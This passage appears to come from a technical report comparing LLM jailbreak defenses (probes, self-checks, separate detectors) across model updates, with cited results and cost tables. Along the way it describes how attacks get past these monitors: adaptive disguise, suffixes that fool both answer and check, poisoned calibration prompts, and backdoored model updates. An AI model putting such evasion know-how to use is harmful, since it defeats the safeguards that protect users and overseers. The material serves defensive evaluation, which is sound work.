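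STShield cut the success rate of AmpleGCG, a program that generates GCG-style suffixes, from 100% to 30% on Vicuna-13B and from 100% to 12% on Llama 2 7B. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. When GPT-4 judged Llama 2's answers instead, the rate fell from 50% to 0%. The extra token added at most 0.03 seconds. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, fell slightly, from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama 2.

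When trained without the simulated jailbreaks, the defended model did no better than the undefended one. The remaining training examples all ended in "safe", so the model had never learned to write anything else. The result therefore doesn't show that a model needs simulated jailbreaks in its training to recognise its own harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues describe no procedure for later updates. If a new technique gets past the token, the operator has to fine-tune the protected model again and check its ordinary answers as well as its safety.

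### What the operator has to refit

The table lists what each design would require when the attacks or the protected model changes. These requirements follow from how the defenses work, and the researchers tested only some of the updates.

| Defense | After a new attack technique | After a change of protected model |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | Refit the token weights with labelled examples | Refit the weights and the rescaling, since both belong to one model's vocabulary and probabilities |
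| GradSafe | Add reference prompts, or train GradSafe-Adapt on labelled examples | Recompute the reference gradients, choose the slices again and reset the threshold |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Generate new examples, then retrain the probe and the separate classifier | Retrain the probe and recheck the thresholds; the separate classifier can stay |
| Leng and colleagues' store | Add entries, which the system does itself when GPT-4o-mini labels the attack correctly | Run the old prompts through the new model to rebuild the store |
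| Test-Time Immunization | Fine-tune the model, which the system does itself when its detector notices the attack | Train the gist token, the classifier and the added weights again, reusing the saved attacks |
| STShield | Repeat the fine-tuning with suitable examples | Repeat the fine-tuning |

Leng and colleagues' system saves activations and simulated responses instead of the original prompts. Activations from one model aren't meaningful in another, so an operator who expects to upgrade the model should keep the prompts too.

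Each of these defenses relies on information about attacks from outside the protected model. Hu and colleagues used human labels, and Xie and colleagues chose reference prompts. Anthropic wrote rules and trained a second classifier, while Leng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. Test-Time Immunization comes closest to running on its own, since its detector determines what the model learns next, but Yu and colleagues first had to train that detector on answers collected from other models. The protected model's signal may become clearer as the model improves, but someone still has to establish what the signal means and check that this meaning still holds after the attacks or the model change.

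## What a self-check inherits when the protected model changes

An operator has to refit a probe when the protected model changes, but can ask a new model on its release day whether a text is harmful. Inherited adaptability therefore applies most directly to self-checks in which the operator asks the model a question.

The case for a self-check is strongest when an attack depends on something the protected model can do. A model that gives a harmful answer in Morse code can presumably read Morse code too, while a small detector may not be able to. Each new language or code the model learns gives attackers another way to disguise harmful content, but it also helps the self-check recognise that content. Developers can also include recent jailbreaks in a new model's safety training, so the new model may recognise techniques that the operator has never heard of.

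A self-check can inherit a new model's knowledge of what is harmful, its ability to recognise disguised requests, its weaknesses, and the calibration of any threshold. An upgrade can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Knowledge of what is harmful

A fair test keeps the answers the same and changes only the model that judges them. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on LLM Self Defense, the yes-or-no check on a finished answer, in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. They attacked two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, with GCG suffixes, and had either the same model or GPT-3.5 check the answers. They also asked each model 150 harmless questions that people had typed into Bing.

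| Model that answered | Model that checked | Attack success rate | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 22.7% | 68.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | None | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | Guanaco-7B | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 87.3% |

Nearly every attack worked without a check, so the success rate with the check is close to the check's miss rate. GPT-3.5 missed far fewer harmful answers than the small models and also blocked fewer harmless ones. A better judge can lower both error rates at once, which moving a threshold cannot do.

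Some of the improvement came from following instructions better, which has little to do with judging harm. Vicuna and Guanaco often failed to answer the yes-or-no question, and instead continued the text they were supposed to judge or returned nothing. A model that already follows simple instructions reliably will not gain this from its next upgrade.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of check on newer models in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding the check lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 21.5% to 17.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 81.5% to 77.7%. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, scored 93.2% without the check and 93.9% with it. Answers to these problems are harmless, so the older models' losses probably came from false alarms, which Qwen3 seems to have avoided.

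It did no better on FalseReject, a benchmark of harmless requests that look malicious. The check lowered Vicuna's score by 8.5 points, Llama 3.1's by 6.3 and Qwen3's by 8.9. Newer models may therefore be better at recognising obviously harmless requests but no better at borderline ones, which cause most false alarms on a specialised service.

### Disguised requests

Recognising a harmful answer is easier than resisting the prompt that led to it. But a self-reminder, an instruction to behave safely that the operator adds to the conversation, relies on the model's judgement while the jailbreak is still in its context. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reminder on Vicuna-7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Against GCG suffixes optimised for individual requests, the reminder lowered the attack success rate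 from 95% to 94% on Vicuna and from 38% to 0% on Llama 2.

This version of Vicuna is Llama 2 7B with different fine-tuning, so neither size nor pretraining explains the difference. Llama 2's developers did far more safety training on their own chat version. A reminder could therefore be less effective on a new model with broader knowledge but weaker safety training.

The result may also be fragile. Shen and colleagues tested a self-reminder on the same version of Vicuna, also against GCG, and the attack success rate fell from 96% to 40%. The same type of defense left 94% of attacks working in the other paper. The two teams used different automatic judges and numbers of attack prompts. Whatever caused the gap, it makes comparing an old model in one paper with a new model in another unreliable.

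Shen and colleagues' own tests cover five models under the same conditions. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The table averages their results for openings of 10, 20 and 40 tokens.

| Protected model | Attack success, no check | Attack success, self-examination | Share of successful attacks that the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
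| Vicuna-7B | 67.0% | 28.3% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.5% | 4.3% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.9% | 8.9% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 24.0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% | 0.8% | 30% |

The last column divides the second rate by the first to estimate the share of successful attacks that the check missed, which is fair if the model gave much the same answers in both runs. That share doesn't fall steadily in larger or newer models. Llama 2 13B missed a larger share than the 7B version, and the newer Llama 3.1 missed the largest share of all. Qwen3 was the safest system by a wide margin, mainly because few attacks worked even before the check ran. Its 30% is uncertain, since the published rates imply only nine successful attacks at each length.

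An operator who replaced Llama 3.1 with Qwen3 would see attack success fall from 24.0% to 0.8%. Most of that drop would come from Qwen3's own refusals, though the operator might attribute it to the self-check. An operator with a separate detector would benefit from those refusals too.

Shen and colleagues conclude that self-reflection works poorly on weakly aligned models (those with little safety training) because it relies on the model's own awareness of risk. Their data are mixed. On Vicuna, which they class as weakly aligned, self-examination produced the largest reductions for any of their models, cutting GCG's success rate from 96% to 12% and AutoDAN's from 86% to 4%. On Llama 3.1, self-examination made no real difference to AutoDAN, whose success rate was 8% without it and 10% with it. Shen and colleagues were also promoting a defense that adds a small, external safety-trained model.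 A more cautious conclusion is that weak safety training makes a model comply more often but doesn't reliably predict how well it will judge its answer afterwards.

Model size matters more when the model has to correct its answer. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen1.5 models of several sizes on questions about social bias. A 1.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve its answers even when it received accurate criticism. A check that only withholds harmful answers doesn't require the model to correct them, so it may suit small models better. These questions weren't jailbreaks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how size affects a model's ability to recognize attacks.

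None of these comparisons tests whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 catch more of their own jailbroken answers. The indirect evidence is discouraging, since more reasoning did not reliably help in Khullar and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2 in *BELLS-O*.

### Probes after an update

A probe can benefit from a better model only if the new activations still mean roughly what the old ones did. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the probes fixed while the models went through twelve kinds of update. Duan counted a drop in AUROC as large if it was at least 0.05. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a harmless one.

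Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for fine-tuning with LoRA and 54% for fine-tuning a quantized model. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes had a large drop in 36% of cases. Their catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented harmfulness but in a somewhat different direction. Duan could often correct for this without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map between their activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes he tried it on, although he counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

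In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found much less damage from larger changes. He trained probes on four base models, which had only been pretrained, and applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat model and to a reasoning model made by training the same base model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.027.

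The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe measures only one direction, so it loses some of the separation between the two groups when that direction rotates. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than the angle alone predicts. The results may be milder because Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

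Tsatsos's data also give a rough measure of how much a frozen probe inherits. He trained new probes on each of the eight successors, and all of them did better than the original probe had on the base model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 family, for example, AUROC was 0.899 on the base model. On the chat model it was 0.926 with the old probe and 0.951 with a new one, so about half of the improvement came without retraining. Averaged over the eight successors, AUROC rose by about 0.005 with the old probe and 0.026 with a new one, so only about a fifth of the improvement came without retraining. These differences are small and uncertain, but they suggest that operators need to retrain the probe to get most of the benefit of a better model.

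### Thresholds

AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but many more harmless prompts end up above the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect across 16 public model updates. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold.

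In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with 999,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to cause this increase. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in the 18 main tests, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have missed the problem.

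The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests and two of the other nine. It fell by at least half in one more test, which makes a probe more likely to miss jailbreaks. The two groups of tests differed in the type of update and in how the model received the prompts, so the results don't show which kinds of update are safest.

The operator can reset the threshold by running the harmless prompts saved from the original calibration through the new model and choosing a threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones was less dependable. It preserved AUROC, but one version left the false alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

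Resetting the threshold also lets attackers weaken the probe by tampering with the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced ten stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so much that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator therefore has to protect the stored prompts as carefully as the probe.

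The same problem can affect a self-check that asks for a risk score from 0 to 10, because a new model may give the same text a different number. The new model may also answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question more or less readily than the old one did. The operator can detect these changes only by measuring both error rates again.

### When one attack fools both the answer and the check

A self-check uses the same model that has just failed to refuse. If the cause of that failure also affects the check, the check will miss the attacks it is meant to catch. This matters more the more strongly the two failures are correlated.

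Let p be the probability that the protected model complies with an attack, q the probability that the check misses it, and r the correlation between these failures. The probability that an attack gets past both is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table shows the result for p = q = 0.1, and again after a model upgrade that halves both.

| Correlation r | Probability that both fail | Successes per 1,000 attacks | After the upgrade |
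|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 55 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100 | 50 |

With no correlation, the check stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past the model, and the upgrade cuts successful attacks by three quarters because both layers improve. With perfect correlation, the check stops nothing, and the upgrade halves successful attacks, just as it would without the check.

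SelfDefend's test of GPT-4 provides enough data to estimate the correlation between the model's failures and those of its self-check. Of 100 PAIR prompts, GPT-4 answered 33 without a defense, its direct check missed 11, and 10 got past both. If the failures were independent, only about 3.6 would have got past both, so the correlation is about 0.43. The highest value these two failure rates allow is 0.50, since the correlation can reach 1 only when the rates are equal. The check still cut successful attacks from 33 to 10, but an operator who had multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the remaining attacks by a factor of nearly three.

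The correlation also depends on the attacker. Someone who knows about the check can search for prompts that defeat both steps, as Brown and colleagues did by getting Vicuna to copy into its answer a string designed to fool its own check. A correlation measured on old attacks may therefore understate the correlation for new ones.

Defenders can try to protect a self-check by keeping the attack text away from it. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why. They had Vicuna answer an AutoDAN prompt, judge whether its answer was harmful, and then answer again. The judgements were nearly always right, but 88% of attacks still succeeded when the system repeated the original prompt before the final answer, compared with 91% without any defense. AutoDAN prompts can tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, so repeating the prompt cancelled the effect of the check. When the system instead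 asked the model to refine its answer based on its judgement, the success rate fell to 29%. Withholding every answer the model judged harmful would have avoided this problem.

Another way is to damage the attack before giving the prompt to the model again. Cao and colleagues' own defense makes up to 20 copies of a prompt, removes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and rejects the prompt if the model refuses more than a fifth of the copies. A GCG suffix usually stops working when parts of it are missing, so the model may refuse the copies even if it would answer the original. On Vicuna, this defense cut GCG's success rate from 98.7% to 10.7%, while the share of harmless questions answered fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. It cut AutoDAN's success rate less, from 90.7% to 42.0%, probably because AutoDAN's attacks use ordinary sentences, which still make sense with some words missing.

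Asking the model what the user intends, instead of whether the prompt is harmful, may also help. But all these methods use the same model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge.

Using another model for the check should lower the correlation further, though not to zero, because some attacks work on many models. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GCG suffixes optimised across several models and requests at once succeeded 83.3% of the time on Vicuna and 78.7% on Guanaco.

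An upgrade can also introduce a planted weakness. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and wants a frozen probe to miss one category of harm. The attack worked for one of the three categories they tried, in three of five runs. Testing on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the damage, but AUROC and the estimated false alarm rate did not. An operator who checks a new model only on harmless prompts could miss this kind of damage.

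### Waiting for the next release

Even a large inherited improvement arrives only when the protected model changes. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out about three months apart, and Anthropic updated the classifiers around Fable 5 twice in between. If new techniques appear at random over a three-month cycle, the average wait for the next model is about six weeks. The wait is longer for techniques that appear too late for that model's safety training. By comparison, each SESG retraining round takes less than a day once staff have examples.

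Self-checking does have an advantage over a separate detector. Developers can retrain a detector against an attack only after someone notices it, whereas a new model may stop an unreported technique because it understands requests better. An operator who stays on an old model because of cost or compatibility doesn't get this benefit.

The operator may also have no control over the release date, and Shire and Kim assume that the operator doesn't know in advance when an update will arrive. A self-check with a threshold can then stop working properly without warning, and the operator has to notice the change before resetting the threshold. A text-based detector still gives the same prompts the same scores when the protected model changes, but the new model's answers may differ from those the detector learned to judge.

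Detectors can also benefit from newer models. SESG's results with other base models suggest that an operator can train a newer base model on the examples collected for the old one. An operator who uses a general-purpose LLM as an outside judge can switch to a newer one without any training, but still needs to measure the new judge's error rates.

In Cao and colleagues' comparison, for example, the protected models stayed the same, and the check improved because GPT-3.5 ran it instead. To get a similar improvement from a self-check, the operator would have had to replace the protected model, which would also have changed the answers ordinary users receive.

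## Testing an update and choosing between the approaches

Retraining a detector, rewording a self-check's question and replacing the protected model can each fix one weakness and introduce another. The operator can test any of these changes by running the old and new versions of the whole system on the same inputs and comparing the results.

| Test | What the operator runs | Failure it can reveal |
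|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples | New prompts that use the technique, none of them used in the update | The update works only on the examples behind it |
| Altered variants | The same technique with a different code, language or story | The defense recognises wording instead of the technique |
| Withheld technique | A type of attack left out of training altogether | The defense works only on types it has met |
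| Old attacks | Jailbreaks that the previous version caught | The update has weakened existing protection |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless requests with the same form or subject as the attacks | The defense flags a form or subject whatever the user wants |
| Ordinary tasks | Questions with known answers, from the fields the service covers | The defense blocks or spoils useful answers |
| Delay and cost | Prompts of realistic length, with time, tokens and memory recorded | The defense is too slow or expensive to run on all traffic |

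For each attack, the operator should record whether the defense flagged it and whether a harmful answer reached the user. If the defense misses an attack but the protected model refuses it, nobody is harmed today, but the attack may succeed when the model next changes.

Small test sets can reveal large problems, but ruling out small ones takes many more examples. If a defense catches all 300 fresh examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. To show that a false alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

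Withholding a jailbreak technique for testing is harder with a self-check than with a detector. An operator can remove the technique from a detector's training data, but the protected model's pretraining or safety training may have included it, and the operator usually can't find out. The closest substitute is to test with a technique that appeared after the model's training ended. A defense that learns during use, such as Self-Evolving Defense, also changes during the test, so the operator should report its results on the first few attempts separately.

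### Leaving one type of jailbreak out of training

Splitting a dataset at random puts the same jailbreak techniques in both the training set and the test set. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They combined two public collections, for a total of 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. With random splits, the detector missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 runs.

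They then removed every example of one type from the training data, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the missing type.

| Type withheld | What the prompt does | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Asks the model to play a part | 4% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on a mode without restrictions | 0% |
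| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to simulate being jailbroken | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 8% |

The miss rate for ethical appeals was nearly five times the rate with random splits. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to ethical appeals being the type least like the others. They group superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking together as privilege escalation, so withholding one of these left two similar types in the training data. Role play was the most common type, so withholding it left the detector with the fewest training examples, which may account for some of the 4%.

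These figures probably understate the danger from a truly new technique. Classifiers with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the type labels, so some prompts of the withheld type probably stayed in the training data. The labelled set also contained only 10 ethical appeals, compared with 112 role-play prompts. The types also share vocabulary. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "ethical", "guidelines" and "morality", which an ethical appeal is likely to use too, but a request in Base64 contains none of them. An operator who copies this test should withhold a whole family of techniques at a time, including at least one family that looks nothing like the rest.

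### Comparing defenses on more than attack success

The *SoK* review by Wang and colleagues also includes a large comparison of defenses, which measures three things:

- Security is the attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the defense, over nine kinds of attack.
- Efficiency is the added delay and the added graphics processor memory.
- Utility is the false alarm rate on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 harmless requests that look toxic.

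They tested 13 versions of nine defenses on two open models, Llama 3 8B and the less resistant Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To rank the defenses overall, they rescaled five measures so that the best defense scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then averaged them. The table shows some of the results. GuardReasoner is a detector that writes out its reasoning before classifying the text, and Gradient Cuff, like GradSafe, uses the protected model's gradients.

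| Defense | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Overall rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% | |
| GuardReasoner on the prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner on the prompt and answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 11 |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 14.3% | 18.5% | 6 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 5 |
| SelfDefend, intent question | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
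| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 10 |
| Llama Guard on the prompt and answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |

The figure for undefended Vicuna is the mean of the nine published rates, which is a little lower than the printed average of 64.9%.

The defense with the lowest attack success rate came last overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Llama Guard came second although it stopped almost nothing on Llama 3, partly because of the scoring method. If a defense reads the model's answer, Wang and colleagues count an attack as getting past it only if a harmful answer gets out, so the model's own refusals improve the defense's score. By the same formula, an answer check that never flagged anything would score about 0.85, higher than the winner, Prompt Guard, at 0.83.

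The ranking also depends heavily on how much weight each measure gets. If delay and memory are left out, the version of GuardReasoner that reads the answer rises from eleventh place to first. Wang and colleagues say that the best choice depends on the deployment. An operator will learn more from the separate measures than from the overall rank.

Averages over attacks hide weaknesses in the same way. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded at least 85% of the time on Llama 3 against every defense except Gradient Cuff (64%). Without X-Teaming, the average attack success rate against GuardReasoner when it checks the prompt would fall from 13.5% to about 4%.

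The comparison is most useful for showing how much each defense depends on the model it protects. One test used the same 1,000 jailbreaks from public sources with Llama 3 and Vicuna as the protected models. GradSafe missed 59.9% of them with Llama 3 and 99.4% with Vicuna. Gradient Cuff missed 5.8% and 35.1%, respectively. GuardReasoner, which reads only the prompt in this version, missed 0.9% with both. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher miss rates with Vicuna to its weaker safety training, although thresholds better suited to Llama 3 may have contributed.

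With the intent question, SelfDefend missed 28.5% of those jailbreaks on one model and 28.6% on the other. In a true self-check, the protected model does the judging, so the rates would probably have differed more. The test therefore probably used SelfDefend's separate fine-tuned detector. The review also shares several authors with SelfDefend.

False alarms depended on what the defense read. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the toxic-looking harmless requests when it read only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also read the answer. The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. Prompt Guard had one of the lower false alarm rates in this test, but it blocked every safe prompt in the 2026 test on XSTest.

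### When a defense harms ordinary answers

A defense can do well on attacks and harmless look-alikes and still make a service worse at ordinary tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, added 11 defenses to small open models and measured the models' accuracy on such tasks. The defenses included Phute and colleagues' self-examination, an early version of SelfDefend, and a rule-based filter that blocks a prompt if its perplexity (how unexpected the text is to a language model) is too high.

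The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

| Task | Self-examination | SelfDefend | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.1 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 1.7 | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| Health questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.8 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Law questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Harder mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 0.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |

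The losses from SelfDefend varied widely between models. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1's score did not fall, while Qwen2's fell by 30.4 points and Mistral's by 53.8. These questions are harmless, so a likely cause is that the smaller models often failed to give the exact reply that releases an answer. In the original tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the effect on ordinary prompts was much smaller.

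Self-examination barely reduced performance on these tasks. However, Shen and colleagues found a clear drop in performance on GSM8K with the same Llama model and a similar check, so the exact setup seems to matter. Self-examination also did worse on harmless prompts that look unsafe, which an operator who tested only mathematics would have missed. On XSTest, it raised Qwen2's full refusals from 8.0% to 21.6%.

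The perplexity filter has the opposite problem. It preserved accuracy almost perfectly, but with the filter on, the systems fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests from the Open Assistant dataset, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. Exam questions use complete, regular sentences, while real users often write short or odd messages, which probably have higher perplexity. The filter also barely changed how often the models answered unsafe requests. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend rule-based filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants.

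The threshold makes a large difference to this kind of filter. Wang and colleagues set a perplexity filter's threshold high enough to pass every prompt in a set of plain harmful requests. The filter raised the fewest false alarms of any defense they compared, but it let through 95.8% of attacks on Llama 3.

Separate detectors can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. With Llama Guard checking answers, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points on health questions and 19 points on law questions, but hardly at all on mathematics. The same detector could therefore suit a mathematics tutoring service but not a hospital. Tests on ordinary tasks need to cover the fields in which people use the service.

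A defense's measured overhead depends on whether it is counted in tokens or in response time. On Llama 3.1, self-examination raised the number of tokens the system read per request from 67 to 624, but the average response time rose only from 12.5 to 14.0 seconds, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each prompt, took 75.2 seconds.

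In Zhang and colleagues' safety tests, SelfDefend was the most effective of the 11 defenses on most of the six models. The models answered 0% to 8.5% of unsafe requests with SelfDefend, compared with 7.5% to 31.5% without a defense. However, these were plain requests with no jailbreak, so the safety results provide little evidence about disguised attacks.

### Testing against an adversary that adapts

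Fixed test sets make defenses look stronger than they are. A benchmark usually runs each attack once, while an attacker can repeat it. The benchmark's attacks also often target other systems, and developers may have used those attacks to train the defense or set its thresholds. Most importantly, the test prompts stay the same after the defense blocks them, whereas an attacker can revise a blocked prompt.

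Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *DARWIN* how large the difference can be. They built an automated adversary that keeps a growing collection of ways to disguise a request and chooses its next attempt based on how the defense reacts. It had up to 60 attempts per request, and an attempt succeeded if the detector labelled the prompt safe and GPT-4o judged that the prompt still had its original harmful purpose.

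| Detector | Plain harmful requests flagged | Requests that got past within 60 attempts | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 98.2% | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.5% | 99.2% | 3.7 |

Both columns of rates use HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Repeated attempts explain only part of Qwen3Guard's result. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of getting past it, 60 attempts would succeed for about 66% of requests, with an average of about 37 attempts per request. The disguises and the use of feedback explain most of the difference. Because the actual average was low, suspending an account after, say, ten blocked prompts would be too late to stop many attacks.

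When the adversary attacked protected models directly, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 93.7% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 78.2%. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge changed none of the four success rates by more than about one percentage point.

Qi and colleagues used the same adversary to train a detector, DARWIN-Guard. They started from Qwen3Guard and ran 20 rounds of 500 examples each. In each round, the adversary disguised prompts to cause errors in the current detector, and they then retrained the detector. The final version caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. The same amount of training on attacks prepared in advance gave 89.6%, so adapting the attacks to the detector's current weaknesses helped.

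The 95.0% is a score on fixed test sets. A harder test used families of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. The share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 54% to 26% as training went on. When the collection of attacks used for training stayed the same throughout, 49% still succeeded. The held-out prompts were also fixed, so an adversary who adapted them would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

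Nine in ten of DARWIN-Guard's training examples were harmless, and half of those were disguised in the same kinds of ways as the attacks. When Qi and colleagues left out the disguised harmless prompts, the detector caught more attacks, but the share of harmless requests it let through on one difficult set fell from 80.0% to 59.0%. That share fell to 25.0% when they left out all the harmless examples. Both of these worse detectors would have scored higher than the original on a test made up only of attacks.

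Training against one adaptive adversary may not protect a system from another. DARWIN's adversary succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against models that two other teams had trained against their own automated adversaries. An operator who trains with one adversary should therefore use a different one for the release test. The operator should allow it the same number of attempts against the old and new versions, and report its success rate after the first attempt and after the last. For a self-check, the adversary has to attack the complete system, because an attack that produces a harmful answer may also get past the check.

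### Screening first or checking every prompt

Adaptive tests and live traffic both involve many prompts, so compute is an important part of the choice. Suppose a small detector uses 1 unit of compute per prompt and a self-check uses 20. Running the detector on every prompt, and the self-check only on the 5% that it flags, uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per prompt, compared with 20 for running the self-check on every prompt.

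This example uses the service with 1,000,000 prompts a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks. It assumes that the screen flags 90% of the jailbreaks. It also assumes that the self-check catches 95% of the jailbreaks it receives and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless prompts, whether or not the screen flagged them.

| | Self-check on every prompt | Self-check on flagged prompts only |
|---|---|---|
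| Cost per day | 20,000,000 units | 2,000,000 units |
| Jailbreaks the self-check reads | 1,000 | 900 |
| Jailbreaks caught | 950 | 855 |
| Jailbreaks missed | 50 | 145 |
| Jailbreaks missed with a perfect self-check | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 491 |

The two-stage arrangement uses 90% fewer units than checking everything and raises far fewer false alarms, because a prompt has to trigger both stages. The real number would probably be higher than 491, since the harmless prompts that the screen flags are likely to be difficult to classify. Checking everything catches 95 more jailbreaks a day but uses 18 million more units, or about 190,000 per extra jailbreak caught.

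The 100 jailbreaks that the screen passes never reach the self-check, so rewording the self-check's question or upgrading the protected model won't catch them. If the two stages tend to miss the same attacks, the total missed falls from 145 towards 100, but it can't go below 100 until the operator updates the screen.

These are often the attacks for which a self-check would be most useful, such as requests in a language or code that only the protected model reads well. If a new technique accounts for 50 of the day's jailbreaks and the screen flags none of them, a self-check that runs only on flagged prompts will catch none. A self-check on every prompt would catch 47 or 48 if it did as well on them as on other attacks. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the protected model's own activations to screen with little compute, which may reduce this gap, but any jailbreak that the probe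 passes still never reaches the second stage.

Lowering the screen's threshold reduces the number of jailbreaks it misses, but flagging 10% of prompts instead of 5% raises the average cost from 2 to 3 units per prompt. The operator can also send a random 1% of the unflagged prompts to the self-check, which adds about 0.19 units to the average cost. This would find roughly one of the 100 jailbreaks the screen misses each day and raise about 95 false alarms. It blocks very few jailbreaks, but it can reveal a technique the screen doesn't recognise and supply examples for retraining the screen.

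### Conditions that favour each approach

The options depend on access to the protected model. With a closed commercial model, the choice is usually between a separate detector and a self-check that asks the model a question. With full access, a probe is an alternative that takes little compute, but GradSafe failed on Vicuna, so it is worth testing first whether the signal is clear in the protected model. If that model has had little safety training, a separate detector is the safer choice.

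When new jailbreak techniques appear every week, the operator needs a defense that can change between model releases. Rewording a self-check's question is the quickest change, followed by retraining a small detector once there are examples of the new technique. Over the long term, a detector works better against a technique that many attackers repeat, while a self-check is more useful against attacks that nobody has reported yet.

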